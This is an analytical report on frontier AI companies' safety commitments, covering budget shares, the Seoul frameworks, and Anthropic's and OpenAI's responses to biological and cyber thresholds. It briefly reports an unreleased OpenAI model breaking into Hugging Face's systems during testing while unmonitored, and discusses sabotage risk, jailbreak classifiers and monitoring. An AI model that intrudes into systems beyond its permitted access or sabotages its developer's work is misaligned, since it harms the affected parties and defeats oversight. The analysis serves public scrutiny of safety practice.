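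Three of the seven experts on the 2026 grading panel, Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, co-wrote the request that a third of research budgets go to safety. Yet none of the index's 37 indicators measures the share of its budget a company spends on safety, presumably because the companies do not publish it.

The large sums OpenAI has announced do not come from its research budget. It told the institute about a $25 billion commitment by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, to be divided between health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's spending on computing power was set to triple to $50 billion in 2026. The $7.5 million grant is about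 0.015 percent of that, though OpenAI also does its own alignment research.

Anthropic came closest to answering the scientists' question. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is less than a fifth of the share the scientists wanted. The estimate covers only one week and leaves out salaries, which could account for much of the cost of safety research.

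The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company published it in September, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown, so the slowdown debate is a likelier reason for the disclosure than the scientists' request three years earlier. Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety as one possible measure but did not promise it. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which is to appear every year, would be a natural place to update them.

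In October Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its stock to a new "public benefit" fund, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The plan needs shareholders' approval, and the fund could receive another 2 percent each time Anthropic's valuation rises by half above a set baseline, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The fund could become very large, but the pledge does not oblige Anthropic to change how it divides its research budget.

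### Why if-then commitments did better

An if-then commitment costs fairly little until a model approaches a threshold, and a company may hope to have the safeguards ready by then. Setting aside a third of the research budget is expensive from the first day. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. A third of the training spending alone would be nearly $1.4 billion.

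The resulting delay to other work can also be roughly estimated. If a company raised safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent to a third without enlarging the total, the share left for everything else would fall from 94 percent to 67 percent, a cut of nearly 30 percent. A company that triples its computing power every year would make up that loss in just under four months. A developer would be reluctant to accept that delay alone while its rivals kept going, even though four months may seem short for five times as much safety research.

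Companies could also reach a third by changing what they count. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute a task needs, it makes up a sixth of the new total. A company that counted this as safety spending would be halfway to the scientists' target on that task without doing any new research. Monitoring does make AI safer, and the scientists' wording arguably allows companies to count it, but they were mainly asking for research on unsolved problems.

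Outsiders would struggle to notice such a change. Epoch AI divides company spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for safety, and it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Companies have also become more secretive in general. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about computing resources. Anyone can at least see whether a company has published a safety framework and read what the company promises in it.

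The counting problem may be solvable. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record every computing job's purpose, running time and number of chips in a database, then classify the jobs and publish the totals. They concede that companies under pressure could exploit loopholes in the basic version, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is probably accurate enough to check a promise of a third, though the error could be as large as the share Anthropic reported.

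Their scheme separates capabilities research from all other research because it is meant to limit capabilities research. This avoids having to define safety research, but somebody still has to decide what counts as capabilities research, and some research advances both safety and capabilities.

### Is a budget share a good measure?

According to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic has cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A low share of compute therefore does not necessarily mean little effort. A share of the whole budget would include salaries and so avoid part of this problem, but it would still measure spending rather than safety. One developer could waste a third of its budget, while another could make a breakthrough with 5 percent. If-then commitments are better in this respect because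 they at least address whether the safeguards are good enough for the model.

The best argument for the request is that if-then commitments depend on research. A company cannot keep a promise to contain a dangerous model if nobody has worked out how to test or contain it, and it needs to pay for that work well before the model exists. A reserved share would also protect safety researchers from losing out to other teams when the company allocates chips each quarter, as the Superalignment team reportedly did.

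Compute is also becoming a better measure of research effort. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to 凤凰网. As AI agents take over work from human researchers, some of the money that would have gone to salaries goes to compute instead, and a safety programme with little compute will increasingly be limited in how much research it can do.

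Fixing a share in advance has some theoretical support. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the constant shares Gan tested, committing to one before knowing how well safety research works makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless the safety research also speeds up capabilities. In the main version of the model, moving compute from customers to safety, with most of the effort early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, which a sceptic about budget shares would question. They support reserving a substantial share, but not a third in particular.

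In November 2026 *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), tried to combine the scientists' two requests. It proposes that companies promise to devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability, and more after that. The post scores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. A company could sign such a promise without paying for it immediately, which removes the most obvious obstacle to the original request. However, the post cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210, so much of the extra safety research would begin only shortly before companies needed the results.

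## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks companies published

On 21 May 2024, the day after *Science* published the scientists' renewed request for if-then commitments, sixteen companies promised governments that they would make such commitments. They signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an online summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The companies agreed to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks, but the text specifies no amount. The clauses on safety frameworks are much more specific.

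Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported signatories from several continents. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax. The last additions to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) date from 7 February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris.

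### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and describe how the company would keep risks below them. The company would also explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models were to the thresholds. According to a footnote, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

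In the Seoul commitments, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds. This promise went further than what the scientists had asked of companies, which left them to choose their own precautions. But each company would still set its own thresholds and judge whether its own safeguards were good enough.

The companies promised much less about outside scrutiny. They would consider external test results, and consult trusted parties such as their home governments about thresholds, only "as appropriate". They would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped to assess their models, frameworks and compliance, so a company that involved no outsiders could meet this commitment by saying so. They could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion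 to the benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted parties such as governments.

A company could change its approach without anyone's consent, as long as it publicly disclosed the change and its reasons. No regulator would enforce the commitments, and there was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep them. At the Bletchley summit six months earlier, four developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The UK's technology department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary promises were enough.

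### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit opened. Nine other signatories had published one by December 2025, bringing the total to twelve out of twenty, according to METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Result by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), OpenAI |
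| Published a framework after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something narrower or more general | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither among the twelve. It does count xAI, which had only a draft until August 2025, six months after the deadline.

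Little had changed among the leading companies by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on nine of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had none, sixteen months after the deadline they had agreed to. DeepSeek and Alibaba also had none, but they had never signed the Seoul commitments.

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed a separate Chinese pledge to define "realistic safety risk baselines". They also operate under Chinese regulations, so they have rules to follow even without a framework. The institute's reviewers still criticised them for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. Mistral has less of an excuse, since its home government hosted the summit at which the framework was due.

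The Seoul deadline probably did more than any statement by scientists to spread these frameworks beyond the leading three companies. Amazon, Cohere and Nvidia were unlikely to lead a campaign about extinction, but each produced a framework after governments asked for one by a set date. Governments could not make every company publish a framework, though, and the six that published nothing have faced no formal penalty under the commitments.

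### Five frameworks compared

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Naver all have frameworks, but their promises differ. The table compares them, mostly using extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. As of June 2026, OpenAI's framework dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025, while Google DeepMind and Meta had revised theirs in April 2026.

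| Company | Risks covered | Example of a threshold | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "Meaningful" help for novices to create a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before deployment; at a higher threshold, during development too | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Help for groups with modest resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A recommended security level, further safeguards and a safety case | A "governance function" |
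| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | For cyberattacks, a score on simple hacking challenges, followed by harder ones | Refusals, monitoring, or a more limited release | A leadership team, in the 2025 version |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | A score on sensitive biology and chemistry questions, with safeguards in place | General safeguards, with none tied to a particular threshold | Unclear |
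| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | None, by METR's count | Conditions for halting deployment, but not development | The board or its risk management committee, on issues that an internal working group selects |

For its biological threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were today's tools, it would include last year's AI models, and each new model might seem to add very little. A long series of small steps could then take novices all the way to a weapon without any one model crossing the threshold. The fixed date prevents this, but the framework sets no number for how much help is "meaningful", so two honest testers could disagree about the same results.

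xAI does use numbers, which makes its thresholds easier to check but not necessarily more useful. Its test measures how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. A good result is some reassurance about people who use the model through xAI's own service, but says little about someone who steals the weights and removes the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute also found no procedure linking a breach of the thresholds to a decision about deployment. OpenAI's threshold is vaguer, but crossing it has a clear consequence: OpenAI may not deploy the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

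Meta's framework is more precise about cyberattacks than about chemical and biological weapons. A model that scores below the threshold on the simple hacking challenges can be rated no higher than moderate risk for cyberattacks, while one that scores above it goes on to harder tests. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta discloses no comparable score and says only that it will use automated tests, expert attacks and human studies.

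The main change in the latest version of Google DeepMind's framework is that assessment starts earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, explains that the company now begins a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The company has also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. It recommends its highest security level for models that could automate AI research.

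Under its framework, Naver tests its models every three months, or whenever their performance has increased sixfold. The framework also includes conditions for halting a deployment, but it gives little detail on thresholds, so an outsider cannot easily predict which test result would lead Naver to halt one.

None of the five companies has given an outsider a veto over its decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process, but the company's leaders can decide without the group. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a deployment that executives wanted.

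### How good are the frameworks?

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. It scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

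Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Meta scored 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20, xAI 16 and Naver 10, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so these numbers do not show that a typical company does a fifth of what it should. A company could score badly despite excellent private practices, or score well while breaking its promises. They also gave credit for including a provision regardless of its quality, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that it had set far too high. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

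An imaginary company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. That score is a better guide to what companies could reasonably do, because each provision already exists. G42, for example, promises an annual external audit, Anthropic specifies its testing frequency in both time and computing power, and OpenAI has a well-defined advisory committee. Some provisions may be harder to combine than the calculation assumes, but many only require a company to write down who is responsible and whether they must act.

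The gap was widest for governance, where the imaginary company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports freely and without suppression, which matters a good deal for the independent scrutiny the scientists wanted. Every company scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk it would tolerate.

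METR's simpler review recorded whether each framework contained certain elements, without scoring their quality. All twelve frameworks had deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. METR's results look much more favorable than SaferAI's because METR counted even a weak accountability clause as present.

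On a strict reading of the halt clause in the Seoul commitments, six of the twenty signatories had put its essential parts into a published framework by December 2025. According to METR's lists, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon and xAI had thresholds but conditions only for halting deployment, and Magic had thresholds but conditions only for halting development. If conditions for halting either one are enough, these three raise the total to nine. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia lacked thresholds.

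Frameworks are promises, and none of this shows how well companies keep them. Wang, Huang and colleagues examined that question for the eight White House commitments of 2023 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

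A company that scored zero for security may still have protected its weights, and it may have good reasons to keep the details of its defences secret. But it could at least publish an auditor's conclusion. Without something like that, outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its promise.

### Late and missing documents

Most disputes about compliance have been over whether a company published a document, probably because anyone can check that. An early one involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, about a week before the Seoul summit. OpenAI said it had evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework and in line with its voluntary commitments, and had found no more than a medium risk. Critics pointed out that it had published neither the results nor the summary scorecard it had promised.

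OpenAI's answer addressed whether it had done the tests, but the critics' complaint was that nobody else could see them. The company published a scorecard for GPT-4o that August, nearly three months after the public began using the model. The delay may have done no harm if the rating was right, but a scorecard published that late is much less useful as a check on the decision to release.

The dispute over xAI's Grok 4 is more serious. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released the model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of hacking ability. xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August.

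xAI can say a few things in its defence. The framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out, and companies circulate drafts precisely so that they can change them. A threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and exceeding a test score does not prove that a model is dangerous in practice. xAI also published a model card for Grok 4 in August.

xAI's delay weakens the first of these points. By July, the company was five months past the date by which it had promised a finished framework, so it could avoid breaking its own rules only because it was late in adopting them. The second could be a good reason to replace a threshold, but the Seoul commitments require companies to explain such changes publicly and to set thresholds that people can use to assess a model. An explanation is most needed when a company removes a threshold soon after a model has exceeded it. xAI fell short of its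 Seoul commitments whether or not Grok 4 was dangerous.

### Can a company break a vague promise?

Some critics think the frameworks are worded so loosely that companies can hardly violate them. If a company promises to reduce severe risks "as appropriate" and then decides that nothing further is appropriate, it has kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues found such language in most frameworks, often at important points such as whether to pause development. Several companies also measure risk relative to what their competitors are doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards without any company breaking its commitments.

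*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, makes a similar complaint. Its author thought the new framework was better organised than the old one and welcomed the attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. But the framework did not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so the author concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

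The usual reply is that nobody yet knows how to write a precise framework for abilities that no model has. Companies that fixed every detail in 2023 would have committed themselves to bad tests, and might have spent their time passing those tests instead of looking for the real dangers. On this view, a framework should start rough and improve with experience. All twelve frameworks have provisions for updates, and the leading companies have used them. METR's *Published company policies* shows Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, and the page for Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions in under two years.

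Some of these revisions have strengthened the promises. Google DeepMind's framework now covers more risks, triggers an assessment earlier and calls for stronger security. But the Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

The reply is a good argument for changing a framework but a poor argument for leaving it vague. If a company writes "we will not deploy a model that scores above 60 on this test" and later finds that the test is useless, it can say so, publish a better test and let others judge its reasons. If it writes "we will manage severe risks appropriately", it never has to explain anything, and readers cannot tell whether it has lowered its standards. A company that expects to learn from experience has more reason to write down what it currently believes. Publishing a list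 of changes with each version would also help, since Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders often could not tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment.

At least some of the existing frameworks are specific enough to matter. In August 2026 OpenAI found that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had. The threshold contains no number, but it describes a recognisable ability, which is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That description was specific enough for OpenAI to apply to its own model, even though doing so caused the company considerable inconvenience.

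The same events also showed how quickly a framework can become outdated. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Most of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wants the new version to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment, and the breach is a good reason to do so. Anyone will be able to compare the two texts to see whether the new version also loosens the threshold that Astra has just crossed.

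## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent: what happened when thresholds were reached

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on thresholds for biological weapons in 2025, more than a year before OpenAI found that Astra had crossed a cyberattack threshold. Anthropic did so in May, when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent. Both companies switched on the required safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that their models had the dangerous capability.

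### What Anthropic tested

By 2025 Anthropic had rewritten the vague misuse threshold in its first policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches the new threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This help is measured against what the same people could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure exactly where to set the threshold. It kept a confidential list of worrying abilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes.

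Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made that decision.

Anthropic described the main experiment in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored an average of 25 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. The table compares the main results with those of Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic assessed at the same time.

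| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
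| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Claude Opus 4 stayed within the acceptable range in the planning trial, and every participant's plan contained a critical failure. But on one virology task, the model scored high enough to indicate the dangerous capability. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, although it still made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

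The margin in the planning trial was also narrow. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same score for Claude Opus 4 would have been 2.86 times the control group's, just over the limit. With groups this small, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying, "We at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out." Anthropic therefore applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, even though that model had also scored in the uncertain range on both virology tasks.

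Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives another reason besides the test results. After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not it had established a need for them, because it wanted practice in running them before they became essential.

### The safeguards it switched on

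Anthropic's advisers thought that people trying to make a weapon would mostly need help over a long period. The deployment safeguards therefore aim to block universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections across many questions. They are not meant to hide isolated facts that anyone can look up.

The most important new protection was a set of classifiers, AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Slower and more accurate monitors checked conversations afterwards. Vetted organisations could get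 exemptions from some of the blocking for legitimate work.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. They had found one by the launch, according to Perrigo. Anthropic fixed it and paid the finder $25,000. The company hoped to strengthen the classifiers against each new jailbreak within days or weeks, partly by training them on many generated variations of it.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the model's weights now had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired after a limited time. Another control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large, this gives the company time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy one terabyte. Anthropic called its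 version preliminary.

The company expected that meeting the security standard would require 5 to 10 percent of its employees, and reported that 5.2 percent worked on security or closely related tasks. It considered the standard met and did not need approval from any outside body.

### The change of 14 May

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2.1, promised controls against "most insider risk", except from highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and also "sophisticated insiders", even those with no state involvement.

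The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. Insiders are sophisticated if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access to them. The standard still covers employees without such access, but they would presumably find the weights harder to steal.

Anthropic called the revision minor and gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. It said the biological threshold was meant to address large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights. The standard also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. With those models, the company was mainly worried about a model sabotaging its work from inside, which could happen without theft.

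Critics had three main objections. First, nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and the change was large if it covered most of the technical staff. Second, the standard still covers criminal hackers, who often take over an employee's account, so defending against them is difficult without also defending against the employee. Third, a thief could publish or sell a stolen model, and many people would then use it without protections.

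The last objection is a good answer to Anthropic's argument about biological weapons. The argument about automated research is even weaker, because a rival could use a stolen model to speed up its own work, but Claude Opus 4 had not reached the threshold for automated research. In practice, requiring a second person's approval gives some protection against the insiders whom the standard no longer covers.

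Anthropic had to meet the security standard, or use equivalent temporary measures, as soon as it decided that it could not rule out the biological capability. If it decided this before 14 May and its security fell short of the old standard, it may have been breaking its own policy until it changed the text. There is no public proof that it did. Dated internal reports would show whether it did, and Anthropic promised in the policy to have an outside review of its compliance with its procedures about once a year.

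Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, separately criticized the company over its 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including the warning-sign tests, before training an ASL-3 model. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that the current one defined thresholds for ASL-4. Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had written the higher thresholds and tested Claude Opus 4 against them, but it had not yet specified the safeguards that the biological weapons threshold would require. It had also openly dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, but it did so in the list of changes for March 2025, where few people other than specialists were likely to see it.

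### OpenAI's first "High" model

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published in June 2025, described the biological safeguards the company was preparing. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). About a month later, the company released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product in the "High" category.

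OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would treat the ChatGPT Agent launch as "High", although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give novices the "meaningful" help that defines that level.

The test scores do not fully explain the decision. *ChatGPT Agent*, a 2025 post by the creator of the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, observes that the product performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had classified below "High". Perhaps OpenAI had been too lenient with o3, or was especially careful with the new product. An agent's ability to work through long tasks and use a person's files and email is also a good reason to treat it differently. NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, stressed these abilities and called the classification a significant step.

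OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. Its launch statement, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, lists training the model to refuse dangerous requests about biology that also has legitimate uses, always-on classifiers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and procedures for handling users who break the rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also includes expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to defeat the protections, in the company's biological safety work.

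Testers who attack a product's refusals and classifiers learn little about whether someone could steal its weights. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI did not make clear whether it claimed to have the security controls that "High" requires. The standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved such a claim. OpenAI repeated the precautionary decision for the reasoning version of GPT-5, in almost the same words.

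### Cyberattacks and automated research in 2026

OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the "Critical" level, rather than applying that level only as a precaution. The level also requires safeguards during development, so the decision affected OpenAI's own work as well as its customers. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had no equivalent. It listed cyberattacks as something to investigate, with possible limits on access, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made them a threshold.

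The hardest decisions at Anthropic have been about automated AI research. Its threshold under the old policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

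When Anthropic had similar doubts about biological weapons, it acted as though Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. This time it decided that the model was below the threshold but did part of the extra work anyway. The practical difference may have been small, since crossing the threshold would mainly have required strong security and a written argument about risks from misaligned models. Still, a reader of the policy could reasonably have expected Anthropic, given its doubts, to declare the threshold crossed.

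Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. In April it clarified that the new threshold for automated research meant doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. It said this did not significantly change the policy. But the clarification ruled out the reading that would probably have triggered the threshold sooner. Researchers could become twice as productive well before progress doubled, because they would still have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish.

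Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card, the company put less weight on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on its overall risk. Anthropic did keep one firm if-then commitment, which is to maintain at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

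### Why it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold

A good score on a biology test is weaker evidence than a bad one, so these tests become less useful as models improve. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the published biology tests.

A test can also stop being useful long before any model gets a perfect score. Experts averaged only 22.1 percent on the virology questions with images, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten them, and Anthropic had judged that model safe enough for ASL-2. By the time the company tested Claude Opus 4, beating the experts no longer showed whether a model needed stronger safeguards.

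Automated research presents the same difficulty. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) wrote that METR, where he is policy director, had spent months designing research tasks that would take skilled people eight hours. Language models already did about as well on them as people did after two hours. Painter concluded that companies would soon have to show that their controls would prevent harm, rather than argue that their models were incapable of causing it.

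Better experiments are possible but expensive. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared seven companies that July and listed only Anthropic as having run a trial with human participants, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one by Meta. These trials used written plans, so they did not test whether people could do the laboratory work or get the equipment, which skeptics about AI-assisted bioweapons regard as the main obstacles. Ho and Berg thought this objection had some merit, but not enough to rule out the danger, and judged Anthropic's decision largely justified.

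They also found Anthropic's numerical limits puzzling. The upper limit, five times the control group's score of 25 percent, would be 125 percent. Anthropic offered an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means 80 percentage points, it would require a score of 105 percent. Unless scores could exceed 100 percent, no model could have crossed the upper limit in this trial, so only the lower limit could have affected the decision. Anthropic acted even though Claude Opus 4 was below it.

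Anthropic had already made its policy less precise. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin in its first policy, and that some tests had left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model. The revised policy dropped the number because the science was not good enough to support it. That was honest, but it left more to the judgement of the people who wanted to release the model.

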